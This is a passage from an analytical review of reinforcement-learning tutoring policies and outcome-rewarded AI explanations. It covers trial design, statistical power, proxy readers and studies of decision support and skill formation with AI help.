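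The comparisons were often weak as well. Among the 24 experiments that found a significant benefit, overall or for some students, 17 (71%) compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other learned policies that had no record of success. Only 6 of the 17 experiments that found no significant benefit (35%) used such weak comparisons. Random choice is much easier to beat than a good teacher's rule of thumb. Suppose a learned policy is 0.30 standard deviations better than random choice and a sensible rule is 0.25 better. Detecting the policy's advantage over random choice takes about 175 students per group, while detecting its 0.05 advantage over the rule takes over 6,000.

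Random choice isn't always a poor baseline, as the experiments with Deep Thought suggested, and random review of vocabulary spaces the words out. But research on teaching offers better rules. Beginners learn more from worked examples and advanced students from solving problems, so a simple rule could start with examples and gradually replace them with problems. The experiments on activity types rarely included such a rule, so they don't show whether the algorithms produced useful policies or only ones better than random choice.

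The successful experiments often reported effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, several times the 0.15 in the Taipei trial. Many of these are probably overestimates, as significant results from small experiments tend to be. Failures are also less likely to be published. The developers of the fractions tutor had been unsure how useful their null results would be to others, and they had not published the second of their two experiments before counting it among the 41.

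*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports a typical recent trial, a classroom study with 104 students in three groups. Two groups used policies learned from logs, which let students choose their next activity but could override the choice. One policy was trained to imitate records of students' choices, and the other to maximize a reward, using conservative Q-learning on a much larger set of logs. The third group, the baseline, got the same activities with no adaptation or choice. All three groups improved. The imitation policy did better than the baseline and had a weaker lead over the reward-trained policy. With about 35 students in each group, only a large difference between two good policies would show up clearly. Because the baseline lacked both adaptation and choice, comparing it with the learned policies can't separate the effects of the two.

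### Trials of chatbot tutors

Trials of chatbots that only follow written instructions, like those in Turkey and Taipei, can't show whether optimizing for learning works, but they do provide baselines for judging optimized tutors. In Turkey, students did worse on the exam after practising with the ordinary chatbot than with a textbook, so an optimized tutor could beat that chatbot by a wide margin and still teach no more than the textbook does. Any trial of an optimized tutor therefore needs to compare it with both a well-instructed chatbot and no AI.

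Stanford University's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers on the effects of generative AI in education in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), up from 20 in March. The count includes randomized trials and quasi-experiments, which compare groups that formed without random assignment. Most of the added papers studied tools for students rather than teachers. Five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. The review advises against generalizing its findings to those schools, and five studies are too few to cover the range of ages, subjects and products.

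### Use and engagement

Students who don't use a tutor dilute its average effect, just as students who learn equally well under any policy do. If 30% of students offered a tutor use it and their scores rise by 0.30 standard deviations, the average rise among everyone offered it is 0.09. Detecting an effect of 0.09 takes more than 1,900 students per group, compared with about 175 for an effect of 0.30. Two trials of the same software can therefore give very different results when one requires its use in class and the other lets students choose whether to use it at home.

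Students who used the tutor were probably more motivated than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the tutor's effect. Researchers can instead divide the average effect of offering the tutor by the share of students who used it, here 0.09 by 0.3. This gives the effect on users if being offered the tutor changes nothing for those who ignore it. It doesn't show what the other students would gain if a school made them use the tutor, since they may have avoided it because it doesn't help them.

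The policy also affects how much students use the system. In Taipei, longer practice may explain nearly all of the gain, and the reward in *Refraction* in effect measured how long people kept playing. In the 2026 classroom study, students under the imitation policy spent significantly longer with the tutor than those under the reward-trained policy (*p* = 0.008), though their lead in learning was weaker. Longer practice helps when students would otherwise do something less useful, but a policy that helps mainly by extending practice loses that benefit in a lesson of fixed length.

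Offline estimates also depend on how students use the tutor. Logs from volunteers on an educational website show how volunteers respond. Importance sampling reweights the tutor's decisions, but it doesn't correct for differences between volunteers and students in a compulsory class. A trial can separate the effect of working longer from the effect of learning more per minute by giving one pair of groups a fixed amount of time and letting another pair work for as long as they like. If the new policy produces larger gains only when students choose how long to work, it helps by keeping them working longer. If it also produces larger gains in equal time, students are learning more per minute.

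## What the results imply for AI explanations rewarded by outcomes

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A doctor, for example, may read a system's assessment of a patient, with an explanation, before choosing a treatment. Developers can train such a system to write explanations that readers like, or they can reward an explanation when its reader then makes a good decision. The second method produces outcome-rewarded explanations. It is similar to training a tutoring system on students' test scores, except that the reward depends on how well people decide.

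The parts of a tutoring system have counterparts in this setting, but none of them matches exactly.

| Tutoring | AI advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The person who decides | May want a good decision and have no interest in learning |
| Test question | A case, such as a patient or a loan application | A wrong answer can do harm |
| Answer key | The right decision | May stay unknown for years, or for good |
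| Practice score, with help | The decision with the explanation in view | Matters in itself |
| Unaided post-test | A later case without the explanation | May never come up |
| Solution handover | A verdict that the person simply accepts | May be what the person asked for |

People who write test questions know the answers, but advice may have to be checked against a fact that emerges later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. That fact may emerge for only some of the decisions. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would have missed the trial date only if the judge releases the defendant.

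Outcomes also depend on luck, which makes the reward much noisier. Suppose a correct decision leads to a good outcome 70% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. An explanation that raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 65% then raises the share of good outcomes only from 62% to 63%. Detecting that improvement takes about 1,500 decisions per explanation with an answer key, the same as for hints on homework problems, but about 37,000 with outcomes alone.

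Students also have to work alone eventually, whereas an adviser may always be available. People who can always consult it seem to have less need to understand its explanations.

### Choosing the kind of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to choose what kind of help people saw. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, a set with pilates is better than one with running for someone who wants to become more flexible. An expert in human movement determined the right answers, each of which depended on one of four concepts: intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety.

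The software could show no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers made the simulated AI recommend the worse set on about a quarter of the questions. The algorithm chose the help based on the concept, whether the AI was right, the participant's earlier results and the participant's need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. These features gave 64 possible states.

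The reward for each choice was

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d,$$

where *p* is 1 if the participant answered the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if the participant later answered a question on the same concept correctly without help. With *λ* = 0 the algorithm optimized the current decision, and with *λ* = 1 it optimized learning.

The training data came from 142 people, each of whom answered 24 questions with randomly chosen help and nine without any. Accuracy on the assisted questions was far easier to learn from than later test performance. The logs held 3,408 assisted answers, but only 852 later test answers that could serve as the learning reward, to cover 256 combinations of state and help. Each of those test answers was only right or wrong, yet it had to represent the effect of four assisted questions.

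The researchers then tested the policies on new people in two experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 316 | 964 |
| Questions with help | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided questions before and after | 6 and 6 | 9 and 9 |
| Decisions: accuracy policy against always showing recommendation and explanation | Accuracy policy better | Accuracy policy better |
| Unaided test: learning policy against accuracy policy | Learning policy better, but only for people with low need for cognition (*p* = 0.02) | No significant difference |
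| Unaided test: learning policy against always showing recommendation and explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, people with high need for cognition got 75% of their decisions right under the accuracy policy, more than people alone (59%) or the AI alone (71.4%).

The accuracy policy achieved much of this by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which it could do because the researchers had supplied that information. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. It is also a large advantage, because on a question with two options, identifying a recommendation as wrong reveals the right answer. In practice, a system would have only an estimate of its own reliability. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) gives some reason to think that choosing when to advise can still work. In its online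 experiment on pretrial-release decisions, people predicted more accurately when a learned policy determined when they received advice than when they always received it, and about as accurately as the risk-assessment algorithm itself.

The results for learning are much weaker. In the first experiment, the learning policy beat only the accuracy policy, and only in one group. That may be because the accuracy policy taught less than usual. Even when the AI recommended the wrong exercises, its explanation contained a true fact about exercise, so a policy that hid those explanations gave people less to learn from. Buçinca and colleagues think the second experiment found no difference because it had fewer assisted questions, and so fewer chances to learn. With roughly 80 people per policy in each group, the experiment would also have missed most differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

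In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they always saw the recommendation too (*p* = 0.04), but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.04). Explanations alone would therefore score differently under a reward for current decisions than under a reward for learning. A reward for satisfaction would not reliably track either outcome, at least among people with high need for cognition, who felt they had learned more under the accuracy policy than under the learning policy, although their test scores did not differ significantly.

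### Training the wording of explanations

Buçinca and colleagues left the explanations unchanged. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues trained a language model to write better ones. Their participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The human texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the AI texts were GPT-5.4's rewrites of those posts. Each explanation was a short list of things to look for in the text, with no verdict.

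The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read explanations from three existing language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Shu and colleagues used the decisions to train a small model that predicts how likely a reader is to answer "AI" after reading a given text and explanation. This model then stood in for people during reinforcement learning. If it predicted that a share *q* of readers would decide correctly, the explanation earned

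$$r = \max\{1 + \ln q,\ -5\},$$

less a charge for length and for drifting too far from the original model. An explanation that leaves half of its readers right earns 0.31. Raising the share to 80% adds 0.47, but lowering it to 20% takes away 0.92, so training punishes misleading explanations more than it rewards helpful ones.

In a randomized experiment, people's accuracy with the trained explanations was an estimated 63.7%. Shu and colleagues report a lead of 8 to 12% over their other methods, including one that trained explanations on another model's preferences and one that rewarded the language model for reaching the right verdict itself. These comparisons are better evidence than the rise from 51.3%, because the earlier volunteers were not part of the randomized experiment.

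The result supports rewarding explanations based on what people do with them rather than on how good they look. Shu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Buçinca and others in which trust and preference ratings did not predict performance and the most useful design got the worst ratings. But calculating the reward required knowing the correct answer for every text, and the researchers knew it only because they had made the AI texts themselves.

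### Right decisions and accepted verdicts

A tutor rewarded for how well students perform while its help is still on the screen learns to give the answer away. An AI adviser rewarded when a person makes the right decision has the same incentive, because the quickest way to get the person to that decision is to state it convincingly.

Suppose some readers always accept the adviser's verdict, while others see only the evidence and decide correctly in 85% of the cases where the adviser is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong.

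| Cases in which the adviser is right | Correct decisions, verdict accepted | Correct decisions, evidence weighed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 78% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% |

An algorithm trained on cases where the adviser is right 80% of the time will choose the convincing verdict, even though people who read that verdict repeat all of the adviser's mistakes and people who weigh the evidence avoid half of them. The two kinds of explanation work equally well when the adviser is right about 77% of the time. If the cases later get harder and the adviser's accuracy falls to 70%, the explanation that has readers weigh the evidence becomes the better one.

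For an adviser that is right 95% of the time, though, the table supports simply giving the verdict. Someone with a sick child wants the right treatment and may not care to learn paediatrics. Giving the answer defeats the purpose of a tutor, but it can be all an adviser needs to do, and the argument for it grows stronger as AI systems become more accurate. In the experiment on AI-written text, for example, Shu and colleagues report that language models were good at the detection task on their own, so people who simply accepted a model's verdict would probably have done better than 63.7%.

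The case for explanations that leave the judgement to people therefore depends not only on the average accuracy of decisions, but also on whether the adviser's mistakes are serious and people can catch them, whether the law holds a person responsible, and whether the person will face later cases. Developers can build the first of these into the reward by including enough cases in which the adviser is wrong and giving them extra weight. Rewarding agreement with the adviser would instead reward explanations even when they lead people to accept its mistakes. Shu and colleagues describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada that selects explanations to bring people's decisions closer to the AI's recommendation, and a reward of this kind is only as good as the recommendations.

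Forbidding explanations from stating a verdict isn't enough to stop them from giving away the answer either, because the choice of things to look for can reveal it. If the trained model writes "look for generic phrasing" mostly about AI texts and "look for odd personal details" mostly about human ones, a reader can learn to answer from the list without examining the text. Volunteers could learn such a pattern because the website showed them the right answer after each decision during data collection. A simple check would be to show some participants the explanation without the text. If they did nearly as well as the others, the explanation would be giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues included a similar check in their reward for tutors by hiding the tutor's words before the test.

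### Teaching by an adviser who stays

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses the case of a person who always has the adviser and so might seem to need no teaching. An algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor combines the results into a prediction using weights that may be wrong. The algorithm's objective is to make the doctor's predictions accurate, now and later.

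In their example, a doctor can use three tests. The true weights are how much each test result should count.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Doctor's weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

When test results are standardized and independent, leaving out a test adds its squared true weight to the average squared error, and using it adds the square of the doctor's error in judging that weight. Leaving out test 1 adds 0.3² = 0.09, while using it adds (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.25. Test 1 is the most informative test, but it makes this doctor's predictions worse, so for a single patient the algorithm should show only tests 2 and 3.

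Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once.

| Patient | Error with tests 2 and 3 | Error with all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |

From the third patient onwards, showing all the tests has the lower total error. The algorithm can also give later patients less weight, using a discount factor *δ* that Noti and colleagues call patience. In this example, teaching is better when *δ* is above 0.64. If *δ* instead represents the chance that the working relationship continues after each patient, teaching is better when the chance of its ending each time is below 36%. Noti and colleagues also prove that, in general, a more patient algorithm or a person who learns faster makes it optimal to show more informative tests.

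The reward in this model never includes unaided decisions, and the adviser is always available. Teaching still increases the reward, because a doctor who understands a test makes better use of it every time the algorithm recommends it. This is a good reply to the claim that a permanent adviser has no reason to teach, but someone who makes a decision only once gains nothing from the lesson, and in an emergency an error with the first patient may matter more than all later errors.

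Noti and colleagues had no human participants, and for their main results they assume that the algorithm has access to both the true weights and the doctor's beliefs. They also assume people's beliefs move towards the truth with experience, but a doctor who rarely finds out whether a diagnosis was correct may not learn this way. Choosing *δ* is a value judgement, much like choosing Atkinson's scale for costs and payoffs, because it sets how many errors today's patients should bear so that later patients do better.

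### Skill after AI help at work

An experiment with programmers found that people can learn less when they have ordinary AI help at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

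According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but it reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15%. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, but the difference was not significant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned how the library works by fixing these errors.

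People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns by watching screen recordings.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
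| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished in 22 minutes. That suggests help can be both quick and instructive, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the library. An experiment that assigned people to assistants that only explain or only write code would separate the effect of the help from these differences between people.

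Two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite found something similar in other kinds of work. Wu and colleagues found that people wrote better posts and emails with generative AI but did not keep the advantage on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues described AI as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with it but lost the extra ability when they stopped using it.

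None of these assistants was rewarded for what people learned, so the studies show what unaided tests can reveal rather than what training on such tests would achieve. A reward for finished tasks would not have reflected the programmers' difference in skill. The AI group did better by that measure, since everyone in it completed the second task while four people in the other group ran out of time.

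Some skills aren't worth preserving. If programmers will always have an assistant that writes correct code, knowing the details of Trio may matter as little as knowing how to do long division. Shen and Tamkin answer that people still have to supervise the code, and that the ability to find errors suffered most. This is convincing for safety-critical software, but less so for a throwaway script, where the user would notice most mistakes by running it.

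Unaided tests are also hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens. Employers could instead compare people's performance on AI-assisted work and on a supervised exam, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that the two also differ in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not be the cause of any gap. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure forgetting or the development of professional skills, which usually takes months.

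An AI adviser can collect a small number of unaided decisions during use. If its help raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, withholding it in a random 5% of cases lowers overall accuracy by 0.75 percentage points. That would be hard to justify for patients, so a hospital would do better to use old cases with known diagnoses, though this takes doctors' time.

### Checking the simulated reader against people

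Training on people directly would avoid the errors of a simulated reader, but it would be very slow. Shu and colleagues used 1,130 texts for reinforcement learning and had the model write eight explanations for each, or 9,040 in one pass. At their first study's rate of about four decisions per explanation, one pass would need some 35,000 human decisions. Their website took four months to collect 21,263 decisions.

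A simulated reader stands in for people, and it has to predict their decisions even for explanations that training has changed. Shu and colleagues trained theirs on explanations by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, then used it to score explanations by a fourth model, Qwen 3.6, as Qwen was trained to get higher scores. On texts it had not seen, the simulated reader predicted 71% of people's decisions correctly, compared with about 60% for always predicting "human", the volunteers' more common answer.

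Shu and colleagues compare the 71% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the share of decisions that match the most common answer for each pair of text and explanation. This ceiling is less informative than it looks, because the most common answer is taken from the same few answers it is compared with. With four answers per pair, the most common one would match 69% of them even if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

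A proxy's accuracy on ordinary explanations doesn't show how it behaves after an algorithm has optimized against it. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a model of a partly informed listener predicted how much different directions would help people find their way through a map. People rated the directions with higher predicted quality as more helpful and took shorter paths with them. This agreement between ratings and performance supports the listener model. But the study compared bad, medium and good directions, and an optimizer would search for directions that the model scores even higher.

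Shu and colleagues ran their randomized experiment as a check after optimization, which takes far fewer decisions than training. Detecting a gap of 8 percentage points at this level of accuracy takes about 600 independent decisions for each kind of explanation. A developer whose system has passed such a check may not need to repeat it after every small update. But the effect of explanations on decisions can also change while the system stays the same. Readers who see the same advice daily may begin to skim it, and employees who have to use a detector may respond differently from volunteers who chose to play with one. New language models may also stop producing the features that the explanations tell people to look for. The simulated reader would still give those explanations high scores, because it was trained on decisions about GPT-5.4's texts.
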